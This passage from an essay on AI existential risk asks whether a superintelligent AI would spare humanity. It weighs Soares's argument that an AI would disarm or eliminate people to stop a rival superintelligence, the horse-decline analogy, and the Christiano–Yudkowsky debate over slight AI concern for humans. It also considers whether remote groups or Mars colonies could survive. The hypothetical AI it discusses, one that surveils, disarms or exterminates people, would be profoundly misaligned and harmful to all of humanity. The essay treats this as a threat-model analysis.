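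At 3% growth a year, energy use doubles about every 23 years, so reaching the second point would take almost 300 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about 13 years. An AI might stop increasing its energy use on Earth long before then, because heat is bad for computers as well as people, and space has far more energy and raw material. But moving its industry into space would not necessarily make people safe. Soares points out that an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth.

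### Would it leave anyone alone?

Soares also thinks people would give an AI a reason to deal with them directly that ants don't give a builder, because people could build a rival superintelligence. He argues that getting rid of people would be easier than watching them forever, because some would try hard to escape notice.

This argument applies much better to engineers with chip factories, who could plausibly build a rival, than to the Sentinelese. AISafety.info grants that an AI might ignore people in remote places as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation. Rebuilding would probably take generations, and an AI could easily monitor a few thousand farmers from orbit. It could also destroy the factories and leave their owners alive. Soares gives a good reason to expect an AI to disarm humanity, but a weaker one to expect it to hunt down everyone. For the most isolated people,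 side effects are probably the greater danger.

People might also hope that an AI would keep them because they were useful. Soares replies with the history of horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. He says the remaining horses are there because some people like them. An AI that could build better workers than humans would likewise need some other reason to keep us.

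That reason could be very slight. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI could leave us our share and still have nearly all of it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated this with Soares, argues that minds shaped by messy processes, as human minds were, may well have a little concern for weaker beings. AISafety.info also allows that an AI might care slightly about people, perhaps because of a deal it had made with them.

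Yudkowsky answered the point about sunlight in 2024 by comparing the AI with Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth about $170 billion. The same tiny share of his fortune would be $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who asks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI would leave us sunlight simply because doing so would take so little of its resources. But Christiano argues that the AI might care a little, and that a little could be enough when so few resources are needed. They still disagree about whether training is likely to produce even that much concern, and comparisons with horses or billionaires can't settle that question.

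### Endemic to one planet

China's Three Gorges Dam displaced more than a million people, roughly one in 5,000 of those alive at the time, but it did not endanger humanity as a species. In this respect, humanity resembles the black garden ant, which lives in so many other places that losing the land a dam covers hardly matters to the species.

If a project altered the whole atmosphere, the same 8.3 billion people would resemble *Lasius balearicus*, an ant that has no higher ground to move to on Majorca. The Earth would then be a single location in the IUCN's sense, and humans live nowhere else. Villages in Greenland and Peru would count as separate locations only if people in one could survive what killed those in the other.

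Some projects would fall between these two. An AI that wanted flat, sunny land might cover the deserts and plains but leave mountain valleys usable. People in bunkers might survive a poisoned atmosphere for a few years, which would be long enough if the damage was temporary but not if the AI kept adding to it. The number of human locations could therefore be anywhere from one to many thousands, depending on how much of the planet the project changed, how quickly and for how long.

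Humanity has no self-sufficient population beyond Earth. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports that 681 people had reached space by February 2024, all of them relying on supplies from the ground. It also mentions a simulation in which 22 settlers were enough for a Mars base, but the base only had to last 28 years and keep at least ten people. *Mars Colonization* cites an estimate that a lasting colony would need at least 5,000 people.

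A colony like that would give people a second place to live if an asteroid hit the Earth or something ruined its air. It would protect them from an AI only if the AI stayed on Earth, and an AI able to remake one planet could probably reach another.
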